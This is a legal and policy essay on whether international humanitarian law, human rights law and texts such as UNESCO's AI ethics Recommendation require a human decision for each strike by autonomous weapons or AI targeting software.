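No IHL treaty states that a human must decide on each strike. Any such duty has to follow from rules that diplomats wrote for commanders with artillery and aircraft. An officer who approves a list of targets at ten seconds each may therefore be doing the job badly without breaking any law. Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. More than 170 states have joined it. The United States, Israel, Iran and Türkiye have not, but many of its rules also bind them as customary law, meaning practices that states generally follow and accept as legally required.

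### The case for a human decision

Article 57 of the Protocol places the duty to take precautions on people, "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, choose weapons and tactics that minimise civilian harm, and call off an attack if they expect the harm to be excessive. The GGE agreed in 2019 that IHL binds states, parties to conflicts and individuals, "not machines". The ICRC concludes that people may leave technical tasks to a machine but must determine for themselves whether an attack is lawful.

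Another reason proportionality is hard to hand over to software is that the value of destroying a target depends on the commander's plans. Suppose a strike on a radar would probably kill three people in a farmhouse. Software might estimate the deaths quite well, but destroying the radar could be very valuable on the eve of an air raid and close to worthless a week later. Since the law provides no formula for weighing the deaths against that value, a programmer would have to supply one, such as a limit of three deaths per radar. A person would then have made the value judgement in advance, without knowing where or when the strike would happen. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanization and Objectivization* (2025) argues that military AI is mechanizing and objectivizing the law of targeting, and a fixed limit of this kind would be an example.

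Attackers must also take precautions after launch. They must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive, so the ICRC holds that instructions given in advance are not enough by themselves. Attackers cannot excuse a missing precaution by saying that the weapon was too fast for anyone to intervene. If they could feasibly use a slower weapon that lets a person stop the strike and spare civilians, the law may require them to use it.

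All this supports a duty of human judgement, but not yet a separate judgement for each strike. Even the ICRC doesn't ask for that. It wants the commander, when activating the weapon, to assess every strike the weapon might make across the whole area and period, allowing for foreseeable changes. A commander who doesn't know what besides enemy vehicles might trigger the weapon is launching an indiscriminate attack. This standard would rule out many searches over farmland and almost any in a town, but a ship's gun on the open sea could easily meet it.

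### Judging before launch

The United States' *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019) argues that a commander can comply with all three rules without knowing the specific target. Its example is a commander who expects tanks to come through a mountain pass and lays anti-tank mines there. The commander cannot know which tank will set one off, but intends to hit only military objectives, can estimate the risk to civilian traffic, and can reduce that risk with warnings, monitoring and mines that deactivate themselves.

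The second argument relies on state practice. In a 2024 submission to the UN, the United States pointed out that states have used weapons that select targets, such as the Aegis and Patriot air-defence systems, for decades "without legal controversy". Patriot shot down allied aircraft in 2003, but the dispute that followed was about safety, not about whether a machine may lawfully select a target. This practice is good evidence that the law doesn't forbid all such weapons. It is much weaker evidence that using them against people or in cities is lawful, because they have mostly been used against missiles and aircraft.

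The United States regards some uses of a machine's output as unlawful. Under draft articles that it proposed with six allies, commanders who rely on autonomous functions must do so in good faith and with due diligence. Whether they may rely on a function can depend on how well it is expected to perform, what alternatives exist and how urgent the situation is. In 2019, the United States had applied similar factors to software that recommends targets. An operator can reasonably rely on the software if it rarely mistakes civilian objects for military ones, other intelligence supports its assessment and fighting is under way. The operator should look for more information before striking if the software often makes that mistake, the context contradicts its assessment and there is no hurry.

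So hastily approving a machine's list could be unlawful even under the US interpretation of the law. The United States also accepts that an operator who reflexively presses a button exercises "little, if any, judgment".

The test is easy to misapply, however. The made-up classifier wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of civilians, so it might well pass, even though 26 per cent of the people on its list were civilians. A legal adviser therefore needs to ask what share of the people on the list are civilians, as well as what the error rate is.

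### How much counts as one attack?

The law regulates "attacks", which the United States and the ICRC define differently. The United States argues that activating a weapon might not be an attack, and that a single firing might be only part of one. The ICRC counts each time a weapon selects and engages a target as an attack, and holds that the attack begins when a person activates the weapon. It points out that under the CCW's amended protocol on mines, several rules that usually govern attacks apply as soon as someone lays a mine.

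Suppose a commander sends ten munitions to destroy ten radars. Nine of the radars are in empty fields, and the tenth is beside an apartment block, where a strike would kill about 15 residents. If the whole operation counts as one attack, the commander must weigh 15 deaths against ten radars, and might be able to defend that. If each strike counts as a separate attack, the commander must weigh 15 deaths against one radar. That is much harder to defend, so the commander has to keep the munitions away from the block.

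The gap is narrower than this suggests, because the ICRC lets commanders consider connected strikes together. If the ten radars belong to one air-defence system, the commander may value each strike for its contribution to defeating that system. But the operation has to be a finite event with defined limits, so an open-ended search for targets would not count as a single attack. The commander must also assess unrelated strikes separately.

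In practice both sides put the judgement before activation. The American paper's test, too, is whether the expected civilian casualties from activating the weapon would be excessive. The most plausible reading of existing law is therefore that a human must decide to attack, and must know enough to foresee what the weapon will hit, but need not decide on each target separately. Human Rights Watch's demand for control at the time of attack generally goes beyond this, but it matches existing law where a check after activation is feasible and could reveal that the strike has become unlawful.

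### Would a reference to human judgement add anything?

Türkiye does not think the existing law of war requires a human decision. At the GGE in September 2026, it said that references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL", according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations. It added that "must" in the text expressed only duties each state already had, and that it was not acknowledging the passages as settled customary law. This last point matters because Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, so the Protocol's rules could bind it mainly through custom.

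Russia told the UN in 2024 that it saw no convincing reason to adapt international humanitarian law (IHL) to autonomous weapons, and that "meaningful human control" had no general relation to law. The United States had called the law of war a "robust and appropriate framework" in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017). In March 2026 it rejected the term "human control" in the UN draft and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), a commentary from the Lieber Institute, a research centre at West Point. China, by contrast, holds that autonomous weapons must stay under meaningful human control to meet IHL standards, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*.

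Even if the word "control" adds nothing to existing law, states that resist it probably do so because other states might later read it as requiring something specific, such as a live radio link to every munition. That concern has some basis, since some campaigners do want control during the attack. By contrast, "good faith" and "care" describe how a person reasons and don't require any ability to stop the weapon.

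If the ICRC's limits largely follow from existing law, it has to explain why it wants a treaty. It says that states disagree about what existing law implies, and that the law does not resolve every humanitarian and ethical concern. The first reason is hard to dispute, since governments that all accept Article 57 have been unable to agree on whether switching on a weapon is an attack. Existing law may well be enough for a careful commander with a good legal adviser, but it gives an engineer or a less careful commander very few definite limits.

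### Weapon reviews under Article 36

Article 36 of the Protocol requires each party, when it studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon, to determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. The United States, which is not a party, reviews its weapons under its own military policy. The ICRC considers reviews important for states outside the Protocol too, but it is disputed whether customary law obliges those states to carry them out.

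Even the parties have a lot of freedom in how they review weapons. Russia, which opposes a universal procedure for autonomous weapons, notes that Article 36 prescribes no method and does not require states to publish the results. Outsiders can therefore rarely tell whether a review was rigorous or took place at all. In its December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS listed reviews among the measures states "should" take. Stop Killer Robots (2026) objected that Article 36 already makes reviews a legal obligation.

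Engineers can measure how often the sensor detects a tank, how often it mistakes a tractor for one, how accurately the munition hits, and whether it deactivates on time. They can repeat the tests at night, in rain and under jamming. A reviewer then compares the results with the weapon's expected use.

But a weapon can pass its tests and still make many mistakes in war. A weapon that makes a mistake in one of every 100 engagements, on average, has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 300 independent tests without one. In 5,000 engagements it would make about 50 mistakes. This calculation also assumes that the war resembles the tests, but the enemy will try to make it different, for instance by using decoys or false signals.

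Machine learning makes the problem worse, especially if the system keeps learning after activation. If engineers freeze the system after training, the reviewer tests the same software that soldiers will use. Testers can find out that it confuses a certain tractor with a tank, and commanders can then avoid farmland, even if nobody can explain the error. If the system keeps learning, soldiers use software that the reviewer never tested. The ICRC thinks such a weapon would probably be indiscriminate by nature, because its user could not foresee its effects. It has similar doubts about complex swarms, whose collective behaviour may be predictable only as probabilities.

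Engineers who retrain a frozen system to recognise a new missile launcher might accidentally make it worse at recognising milk tankers. The ICRC holds that a change affecting how a weapon selects or engages targets requires a new review. This is sensible, but an armed force that changes its drones' targeting software every week would need a review every week. Automatically rerunning the old tests would catch some errors quickly, but only the kinds that someone had thought to test for.

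A weapon's review cannot approve the later attacks made with it. A reviewer may find that a munition is lawful against radars in open country, and a commander may then use it in a suburb. The American paper warns, for example, that a weapon designed to follow a target chosen by an operator may cause unexpected problems if commanders use it to find targets on its own. The review therefore has to produce limits on the weapon's use that reach commanders through training and standing orders.

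### The Martens clause

Even if no specific rule requires a human decision, one can still argue that the law does. This argument usually rests on the Martens clause, named after the Russian delegate who proposed it at the 1899 Hague peace conference. The clause provides that in cases the treaties don't cover, people remain protected by established custom, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. The Geneva Conventions and Additional Protocol I contain later versions.

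Opponents of autonomous weapons, including Human Rights Watch, have argued that machines that kill without human judgement offend humanity and public conscience. In the strongest form of this argument, that alone would make the weapons unlawful. Russia disagrees, saying that humanity and public conscience cannot be the "absolute and sole sufficient condition" for banning a weapon.

The United States reads the clause in almost the opposite way, as an instruction to fall back on the basic principles of IHL when no specific rule applies. One of those principles is humanity, so on this reading, using a new weapon that protects civilians better is probably more ethical than refusing to. This is a legal version of Ronald Arkin's argument for military robots, and it too depends on evidence that the weapons do protect civilians better.

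It is also unclear how a court would identify the public conscience. Opinion polls, UN votes and statements by religious leaders could all serve as evidence, and they may conflict. Many people find nuclear weapons at least as repugnant as autonomous ones, yet the International Court of Justice, which cited the clause in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, did not find that international law comprehensively banned them. The clause does mean that an act is not lawful merely because no treaty forbids it, but it is weak as the only basis for a duty to have a human decide each strike.

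### Criminal, command and state responsibility

Suppose a munition with a hidden software fault hits a hospital's weather radar and kills six people. The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians, or to launch an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. The court generally requires the accused to have meant to cause the result, or to have known that it would follow in the ordinary course of events. A commander who did not know about the fault would not meet either condition.

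The harder case is a commander who had heard that the sensor was unreliable and launched anyway, which is recklessness. In a 2003 judgment on attacks on civilians in Sarajevo, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness was enough for guilt, though mere negligence was not. The Rome Statute's general standard seems to require more. Many of the armed forces with the most advanced weapons belong to states that have not joined the Rome Statute, including the United States, Russia, China and Israel, so their own courts would usually have to try such cases.

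Command responsibility only partly fills this gap. Articles 86 and 87 of the Protocol require commanders to prevent and punish breaches by their subordinates. Commanders may be guilty if they did nothing when they knew, or had information that should have made it clear, that a subordinate was about to commit a crime. The Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026) lists these articles among the rules that Russia considers sufficient. But the doctrine applies only if a subordinate commits a breach, and a machine can't commit one because it has no legal duties. If the operator made an innocent mistake, there may be no crime that the commander failed to prevent.

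Commanders are still responsible for their own orders. Russia places responsibility on the official who assigns the mission and orders the weapon's use, and expects that person to understand how the weapon works. The United States says that using an autonomous weapon does not excuse anyone from responsibility, and suggests that automatic logs could make investigations easier. Logs would help establish what an officer knew and when, but an honest mistake would still not be a crime.

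State responsibility doesn't depend on a guilty individual. A state answers for the conduct of its armed forces, and if that conduct breaches international law, the state must stop it and make reparation. The *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2022) confirmed by consensus that this covers wrongful acts involving autonomous weapons. But there must still be a breach, and Article 57 requires only feasible precautions, so the state, too, may not be responsible for a fault that no reasonable effort could have revealed.

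| What went wrong | Did the commander commit a war crime? | Did the state breach IHL? |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden fault that no feasible check would have revealed | No | Probably not |
| Staff carelessly skipped a feasible check | Generally no | Yes |
| The commander ignored a serious known risk to civilians | Depends on whether recklessness is enough | Yes |
| The commander set the weapon to attack civilians | Yes | Yes |

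The strike on the school in Minab could belong in the second row. If US staff could feasibly have compared the old database entry with recent images, failing to do so would breach the duty to verify the target, even if no single person knew enough to be guilty of a crime. Convicting someone would require evidence of what that person knew.

Making a state pay is often difficult because international courts can hear a case only if the states involved have consented to their jurisdiction. Iran sued the United States over Iran Air Flight 655, and the two states settled in 1996, nearly eight years after the *Vincennes* shot the airliner down. The United States agreed to pay 61.8 million dollars to the victims' families without admitting legal liability.

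Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chairs the GGE, told Reuters that some states want new rules to close what its report, carried by ThePrint, called "supposed accountability gaps". A treaty on autonomous weapons could close part of the gap by replacing vague duties with specific ones. If it limited a weapon's search to ten minutes, for example, investigators could use the weapon's log to establish that the state had breached the treaty. The treaty would not, and probably should not, make anyone criminally liable for an unforeseeable error.

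### The stricter standard for policing

Armed forces also guard borders, run checkpoints and put down riots, and some of the weapons they buy end up with the police. Human rights law governs most of this work, and it comes much closer than the law of war to requiring a human decision about each person.

In war a soldier may generally shoot enemy fighters because they are enemy fighters, even when they are asleep. Police officers may intentionally kill only when this is strictly unavoidable to protect life, and they must normally try lesser means first. Proportionality under human rights law also takes into account harm to the person the police are shooting at, whereas under IHL the death of a lawful target doesn't count against the attack.

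A target profile fits this standard very badly. For example, a gun on a border fence might fire at anyone who crosses at night. On a wartime front line without civilians, its owner might at least argue that everyone who crosses is an enemy soldier. In peacetime, the people crossing would be smugglers, refugees and sometimes lost hikers, and hardly any of them would be about to kill someone. To meet the human-rights standard, the weapon would have to determine what each person is doing, whether a warning has failed and whether an arrest is possible. The ICRC concludes that using autonomous weapons against people in law enforcement would likely be incompatible with human rights law.

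Human rights courts also examine the information behind a decision to shoot. In 1988 British soldiers in Gibraltar killed three members of the Irish Republican Army because their superiors had told them that the suspects could set off a car bomb by remote control. The suspects were unarmed and there was no bomb in the car. In 1995 the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the soldiers had honestly believed what they were told, but found by ten votes to nine that Britain had violated the right to life, partly because the authorities had not sufficiently allowed for the possibility that their intelligence was wrong. A police force that passed on a machine's mistaken assessment as fact could lose a case on the same ground, even if a human fired the shots.

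## What do general AI ethics recommendations say about lethal decisions?

No treaty on the law of war explicitly reserves the decision to kill for human beings, but UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) comes close. Paragraph 36 ends: "As a rule, life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems." The member states of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted the document in November 2021. It covers subjects ranging from museums to carbon emissions.

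That sentence does not bind armies. If it did, much of the diplomacy on autonomous weapons would be unnecessary. It is also unclear whether its drafters had armies in mind.

### Two sentences on life and death

Paragraph 26 adds that "final human determination should apply" if a decision would be hard to reverse or may be a matter of life and death.

"Final" in paragraph 26 means that a person must decide last. An officer who approves 40 buildings at ten seconds each does decide last, so this practice arguably complies. A loitering munition that finds its own radar target does not comply, unless the launch counts as the human determination. "Ceded" in paragraph 36 concerns who really makes the choice. An officer who would approve anything on the screen has arguably ceded the decision, even while signing for it. Approval without scrutiny is therefore harder to reconcile with paragraph 36 than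 with paragraph 26, and the reverse is true of weapons that search for their own targets.

Paragraph 36 uses the phrase "as a rule", which ordinarily means "usually". It therefore allows exceptions, though it names none. An obvious candidate is a ship's gun that has ten seconds to stop a missile. The preceding sentence supports reading the paragraph this way, since it accepts that people may choose to rely on AI "for reasons of efficacy" and cede control in limited contexts. But efficacy is the reason armies buy nearly all of their software. Without a list of exceptions or a test for them, a defence ministry could claim that most of its systems are exempt.

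UNESCO's members used both "should" and the stronger "must". They wrote that ultimate responsibility "must always" lie with people or legal entities such as companies, and that humans are "always" to make the final decision on diagnosis and treatment. Read literally, the text protects human control more strongly in minor medical decisions than in decisions to kill. This is probably an accident of drafting by a very large group, and little should be inferred from it. But the medical rule shows that the members could have written an absolute rule for lethal decisions.

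### Does the Recommendation cover armed forces?

The text does not exclude defence. It addresses states "as AI actors", a term that includes public entities, and an army is a public entity. Deciding whether to kill an enemy soldier is a life and death decision.

There are also good reasons to think the drafters were not writing about war. Paragraph 1 limits the document to issues within UNESCO's mandate. The words "weapon" and "military" never appear. The preamble names ten treaties, on subjects from refugees to education, but not the Geneva Conventions. The strongest evidence is paragraph 14, which provides that no human being should be harmed physically during any phase of an AI system's life cycle. Applied to war, this would forbid every weapon that contains AI, even one with a person in control throughout, which few of the governments that adopted the document can have intended.

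Across UNESCO's drafts, references to weapons and violence disappeared while the wording on life and death grew stronger. *Toward a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020), a working paper for the first group of experts, included a note that AI should never operate out of human control if it is to contribute to peace. The experts then wrote the *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020), revised it that September as the *Draft Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, and handed it to governments, which negotiated the version titled *Draft Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* (2021).

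| Version | Weapons and conflict | Life and death |
|---|---|---|
| First version, May 2020 | AI systems should avoid conflict and violence | No specific rule; people keep ultimate responsibility |
| Experts' revision, September 2020 | Clause on violence gone; "weaponization" listed among the ethical issues | Final human determination |
| Negotiated text, June 2021 | "Weaponization" gone; "security and policing, dual use" listed instead; "peaceful use" added as an aim | Final human determination, extended to irreversible decisions; the "as a rule" sentence added |

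Governments probably added the "as a rule" sentence during the talks of 2021. *UNESCO's Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (2021), an April commentary by the human rights organisation Global Partners Digital, which had followed the talks, criticised the rule on final human determination as too narrow and did not mention the "as a rule" sentence. In August the organisation welcomed the new sentence but thought it too weak, because it wanted human oversight wherever AI might seriously affect someone's rights. Its examples, such as criminal sentencing, were civilian.

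UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021), the official record of the negotiations, covers more than 300 amendments. Governments argued about gender, whistle-blowers, open data and whether AI could ever have legal personality. The rapporteur recorded no dispute about weapons or about either sentence on life and death. A few states wanted more references to "peace, security and stability", but most others refused because they thought the text already covered the subject. They also rejected language against economic sanctions because they considered issues of international law and security to be outside UNESCO's mandate.

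This reasoning about sanctions would apply at least as well to missiles. The most plausible reading is that the Recommendation does not address military use. Its general wording is broad enough to cover a defence ministry, but the ministry could reasonably argue that UNESCO's members never meant to regulate it. That may also be why nobody disputed the sentence. Governments that have spent years arguing about "human control" in the weapons talks would probably not have accepted it without comment if they had thought it applied to their air forces.

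*Ethics of autonomous weapons systems and its applicability to any AI systems* (Gómez de Ágreda, 2020) found that most existing AI ethics codes likewise address civilian uses and largely ignore weapons, although most AI technologies serve both. Ethical work on weapons has mostly been done outside these codes. For example, ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) came out of an expert meeting on this subject alone and argued that ethics, as well as law, requires human control over the use of force.

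### What members have to do

UNESCO's constitution requires a two-thirds majority in the General Conference to adopt a convention, which binds the states that ratify it. Recommendations need only a simple majority, and states do not ratify them.

Each member must still submit a recommendation to its "competent authorities", meaning whichever parliament or ministry could act on it, within a year of the session at which UNESCO adopts it. Members must also report on what they have done. So by late November 2022 every member government should have submitted the sentence about life and death to authorities that had the power to apply it, but no duty to.

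Russia proposed saying explicitly that states apply the text "on a voluntary basis". Several governments thought this was obvious, but they accepted the words. Russia also complained that the chapter on monitoring overemphasized evaluation.

Monitoring of the UNESCO Recommendation is light. According to the working paper of April 2020, members generally report every four years, which put the first round at around 2025. UNESCO offers a method for assessing how ready a country is to apply the text, but only to "interested" members. States "may wish to consider" setting up an ethics commission or an observatory. There are no inspections and no complaints procedure. The chapter does not mention defence ministries, so a government could report fully on its schools, hospitals and courts and leave out its army. There is no public sign that any defence ministry has changed how it selects targets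 because of the Recommendation.

The United States was not a UNESCO member in 2021 and took part in the negotiations as an observer. It rejoined in 2023, but in July 2025 the State Department announced that it would leave again on 31 December 2026. Israel left at the end of 2018 and has not rejoined. From January 2027, the two countries whose targeting software has attracted the most attention will probably both be outside UNESCO. This makes little legal difference because members may also ignore the text, but members do have a duty to report.

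Members also protected themselves with paragraph 141, which rules out any reading that alters states' obligations or rights under international law. A state that believes it has a right to defend its ships with an automatic gun keeps that right. The paragraph also means that no army can use the flexibility of "as a rule" to excuse an attack that the law of war forbids.

### The principles applied to a munition and a target list

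Suppose a conscientious defence ministry applied the Recommendation anyway to assess two systems. One is the loitering munition that searches 100 square kilometres of farmland for radars. The other is the made-up classifier from earlier, which analyses the phone records of a million adults and lists 36,700 of them as fighters, of whom 9,700 are civilians.

**Proportionality** here means that an AI method suits a legitimate aim and goes no further than necessary, which differs from its meaning in the law of war. If intelligence has already located the radar, the ministry can use an ordinary guided missile and doesn't need a weapon that searches. If nobody knows where the radar is, searching is necessary, and the only remaining requirement is that the method be "appropriate to the context", which doesn't specify whether farmland is an appropriate context.

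The same principle gives a definite answer about the target list. Paragraph 26 also provides that AI systems should not be used for mass surveillance, and software that analyses everyone's phone records fits that description. On a plain reading, the ministry should not build the classifier, however carefully officers check its output. The ministry would reply that collecting intelligence on an enemy is a normal part of war and that UNESCO never defined the term "mass surveillance", but most of the million adults are not the enemy. This provision is the Recommendation's clearest instruction on targeting, although it was probably written about governments watching their own citizens.

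UNESCO's **safety** principle calls for avoiding "unwanted harms", a phrase that is hard to apply to weapons. If a munition meant for enemy radars dives on a weather radar, the harm is unwanted. The principle doesn't cover the deaths of enemy radar operators, because the commander accepts or even seeks them. It is unclear whether it covers a family living beside the radar, whom the commander does not want to kill but may foresee killing and attack anyway. The law of war has a rule for this last case, but UNESCO's principle is too general to resolve it.

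The advice on testing is more useful. Paragraph 51 calls for broad testing of risky systems before their release, in real-world conditions if necessary. The ministry could fly the munition over weather and airport radars and count its mistakes, and it could place decoys to see how easily an enemy could lure the weapon towards a hospital. To test the classifier, it could take 200 names from the list, have analysts spend a day on each, and work out what share are civilians. Because about a quarter of the list is wrong, the sample should contain around 50 civilians, enough to reveal the problem.

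Human oversight depends on what counts as the decision. Global Issues' *The Slippery Slope to Autonomous Killing Machines* (2019), a commentary opposed to such weapons, gives two examples. An operator steers the Polish-made Warmate 2 by remote control, but the missile can switch to a fully autonomous mode once it has a target. Crews can assign the Dual-Mode Brimstone missile an area to search for objects of a set type. If a person chose the Warmate's target, a human has made the determination, but it stops being final if the person can no longer cancel the attack. With Brimstone in that mode, a person has determined the area and the type of object but not the specific object. Defenders of the weapon will say that the life and death decision was the launch, critics will say that it was the selection of the object, and nothing in UNESCO's text could settle the disagreement.

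Checking the list thoroughly enough to catch most of the wrong names would take 20 officers weeks, but the commander wants it tomorrow. The Recommendation favours the slower check but doesn't say how long it should take. It also extends oversight to "inclusive public oversight, as appropriate". An army will not publish its target list, but it could let a parliamentary committee with security clearance examine how staff compile it.

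**Transparency** conflicts most directly with military practice. Under paragraph 38, people should know when AI has informed a decision that affects their safety, and they should be able to learn the reasons and put their case to a staff member who can correct the decision. Such a hearing would benefit the 9,700 civilians on the list, but it would also warn the 27,000 fighters, who could then move to avoid attack. Since the army can't tell the two groups apart, it can't offer a hearing to either.

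The negotiators allowed for this in part by letting states balance transparency against safety and security, and a defence ministry would treat nearly everything as a security matter. A smaller version of the same dispute arose in the talks. The text provides for sharing code or data when AI seriously threatens human rights, and Singapore objected that nobody had specified who would receive it. Making the munition's target profile public could help the enemy build better decoys, but an outside inspector could study it in secret.

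One part of the principle still applies in a targeting cell. A decision with lasting effects should come with a "meaningful explanation", and the officer who approves the target can receive one even if the target can't. For example, a list of the records that led to the flag would be better than just a label and a confidence score.

**Accountability** is the principle that armed forces could apply most easily. It holds that responsibility should always be attributable to people or organisations according to their role, and that designers should make systems auditable and traceable. The munition could log who launched it, which area and profile they set, and which software version it carried. The classifier could log who chose the threshold, who supplied the data and who approved each name. After a strike like the one in Minab, these records could show who had last checked the entry for the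 school. Keeping them doesn't slow an attack, and investigators can read them afterwards in private.

The Recommendation also provides for the protection of whistle-blowers, which would help an analyst whose superiors ignore a warning about bad data. Russia and Iran noted that their laws do not provide for this. Members also agreed that AI systems should not have legal personality, so nobody could blame the munition, although Japan wanted to leave that question open. The principle provides no way to divide responsibility. If a threshold set too low, old data and a ten-second review led to a wrongful death, three people would have contributed "corresponding to their role", and a court would still have to work out what each of them had done wrong.

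### Binding texts that leave defence out

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, adopted its own AI principles in 2019. They are non-binding too, and the United States supports them. In the 2019 wording, which UNESCO reproduced in its working paper, those who build and use AI should adopt safeguards appropriate to the context, "such as capacity for human determination". A 2024 revision replaced this phrase with human agency and oversight, and added that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm. A crew that can recall its munition by radio would meet this standard even if it never received a picture. The OECD principles contain no rule about life and death decisions and don't mention armed forces.

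The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, is law, and a company that breaks its strictest rules can be fined up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act also contains detail that UNESCO's text lacks. For systems it classes as high-risk, such as many of those used in hiring or policing, the people overseeing them must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. If the system recognises faces at a distance, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for police and border agencies.

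None of this applies to AI that states or companies supply or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act may require two people to confirm a face match before a building's owner acts on it, but it sets no such requirement for a military strike, which one officer can approve in ten seconds. In the preamble, the legislators explain that the EU's treaties leave national security to its members and that international law is the more suitable framework for lethal force. The exclusion depends on the system's purpose, not its owner, so the Act would apply if the army lent its target-list software to the police to pick out suspects.

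The Council of Europe, a separate organisation of 46 countries that runs the European Court of Human Rights, opened a treaty on AI for signature in 2024. The treaty binds the states that ratify it to ensure oversight and accountability for AI that could affect human rights. Article 3 excludes national defence. The negotiators had little choice, because the Council's 1949 founding statute excludes defence from all its work. The exclusion probably also made it easier for the United States and Israel to sign.

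| Text | Binding? | Armed forces | On human decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO Recommendation | No | Not mentioned | People should keep life and death decisions, "as a rule" |
| OECD principles | No | Not mentioned | Human oversight, as the context requires |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Outside its scope | Detailed duties for high-risk civilian systems |
| Council of Europe convention | Yes, on states that ratify | Outside its scope | General duties of oversight and accountability |

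The broadest language about life and death is thus in a non-binding text, while the binding texts don't apply on the battlefield. This is roughly what one would expect, because a government can accept a sweeping sentence if there is no penalty for ignoring it. When a draft law carries fines or lets people sue, every ministry checks what it would have to change, and defence ministries usually ask to be left out. The limits on what the EU and the Council of Europe may regulate also favoured leaving out military uses, and it is hard to say how much each factor mattered.

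The exclusions are not inevitable, however. In a paper on uncrewed weapons, COMECE (2019), the body that represents Catholic bishops to the EU, welcomed a plan to bar lethal autonomous weapons from the European Defence Fund, which pays for military research. The EU made the plan law in 2021. The fund may not support lethal autonomous weapons that leave no possibility of meaningful human control over decisions to select and attack people, though it may pay for defensive countermeasures. Although the EU could not tell its members how to fight, it could set a condition on its own funding. The resulting rule on lethal decisions is binding but much narrower than UNESCO's sentence, because a member state can still develop the weapons with its own money.

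Other bodies have tried to use non-binding texts to get around their limits. A report for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE) proposed at least a non-binding code of conduct on lethal autonomous weapons, which could guide negotiators of a later convention. Governments have also written declarations specifically for their armed forces.

### Papal guidance

Pope Leo XIV has used stronger wording than UNESCO. His first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, published in May 2026, concerns protecting the human person in the age of AI. In October he told a group of AI scientists that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight, according to Catholic World News, whose account does not include UNESCO's qualifier "as a rule".

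This guidance differs in addressing the consciences of individuals, and governments don't have to report whether they comply. A Catholic engineer might refuse to work on a target-list generator because of it, or an officer might take longer over an approval. Such effects are real but nearly impossible to measure. The Pope also told the scientists that many of the ethical principles for AI are already known, but the institutions to put them into practice are missing. UNESCO's critics have made much the same complaint.

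### Empty ethics or early law?

Critics argue that texts like UNESCO's let governments look responsible without changing anything. UNESCO's own working paper described many AI ethics guidelines as vague and hard to implement, and listed "What if recommendations are not applied?" among the questions for the drafters. The only answer in the adopted text is further reporting. Global Partners Digital objected in April 2021 that the draft contained around 100 policy recommendations in no order of importance, which gave human oversight no more prominence than advice to museums. It also warned that some governments might use ethics to escape human rights law, which already binds them. Several governments shared this concern during the talks and insisted that human rights law take priority over ethical principles.

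A defence ministry could also quote paragraph 36 as proof of its good intentions and then treat every weapon system it owns as an exception.

Inter Press Service's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) reports that when journalists raised the problem, UNESCO officials replied that members realised the world "needs" such an agreement and that it was a step in the right direction. This is a weak argument. UNESCO makes a better one in a leaflet, which says the Recommendation anticipates moral obligations "yet to be codified". Ethical texts do sometimes become law. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights was a non-binding resolution in 1948, and states turned most of it into two treaties in 1966. Global Partners Digital criticised the Recommendation but expected that states with no treaty to consult would use it for guidance and quote it in other negotiations.

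There is good evidence that this happens with AI. Both the EU and the Council of Europe based their legal definitions of an AI system largely on the OECD's. Influence can also run the other way. AlgorithmWatch's *UNESCO adopts Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* (2021) praised the text for language on mass surveillance that was missing from the EU's draft law. But the EU's draft already banned social scoring, where a government rates its citizens' behaviour, in April 2021. UNESCO's negotiators seem to have added their ban afterwards, so the non-binding text may have followed the draft law.

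The reply is therefore fairly convincing for civilian AI. For lethal decisions it is mostly a hope, because the examples all concern definitions and civilian uses, and the binding texts that borrowed from non-binding ones exclude defence. The diplomats negotiating on autonomous weapons have developed their own vocabulary and have deleted ethical considerations from their draft. A state could still raise paragraph 36 in those talks, or write it into its military rules with a list of exceptions. Until one does, the sentence is most useful to people outside government. For example, a member of parliament can point out that the country accepted it in 2021 and ask the defence minister which decisions it covers and what the exceptions are.

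## What have states promised about military AI without binding themselves?

Between 2019 and 2026, governments agreed on seven main texts about how armed forces should use AI, none of which is a treaty. All seven deal explicitly with weapons or military operations, so a defence ministry can't claim, as it might about UNESCO's Recommendation, that the negotiators weren't thinking about military AI.

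### Responsibility, interaction and off switches

The CCW's parties adopted 11 guiding principles on lethal autonomous weapons in 2019. The parties decide by consensus, so the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel all accepted the list. None of the other six texts was accepted by all five. Under one principle, humans must retain responsibility for decisions on using weapons, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*).

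Under another principle, "human-machine interaction" should ensure that any use of a weapon complies with international law. The interaction may take various forms at various stages of the weapon's life. This is a very low bar, since an engineer who tests a loitering munition interacts with it, and so does a crew that launches it and then stops monitoring it. In effect, the principle requires a lawful result, which IHL already required. The parties also agreed not to anthropomorphise the weapons, which fits the ICRC's objection to saying that machines decide anything.

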